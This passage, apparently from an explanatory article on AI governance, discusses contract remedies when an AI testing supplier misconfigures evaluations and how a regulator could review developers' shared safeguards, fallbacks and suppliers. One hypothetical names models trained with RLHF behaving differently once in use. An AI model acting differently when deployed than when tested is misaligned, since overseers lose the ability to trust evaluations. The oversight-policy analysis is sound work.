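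SC Media proposes a more limited remedy for suppliers. If a testing company discovers that it set up a test incorrectly, its contracts should require it to tell each client whether the fault affected that client's results. This would have answered one of the questions Irregular's clients faced in July. Clients still wouldn't know how many other developers had the same problem, or what to do if no other company could take over the tests.

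A regulator could go further by adapting the EU's rules for reviewing banks' plans. It could ask each developer to list its main safeguards, fallbacks and suppliers, and look for any that several developers share. It could then ask every developer what it would do in the month after the same hypothetical failure, such as the discovery that models trained with RLHF behave differently once they are in use. If they all planned to seek help from METR, or to replace RLHF with RLAIF, the regulator would know that the plans were weaker than they looked. Like a bank supervisor, it would still see only the plans of the firms it supervised.
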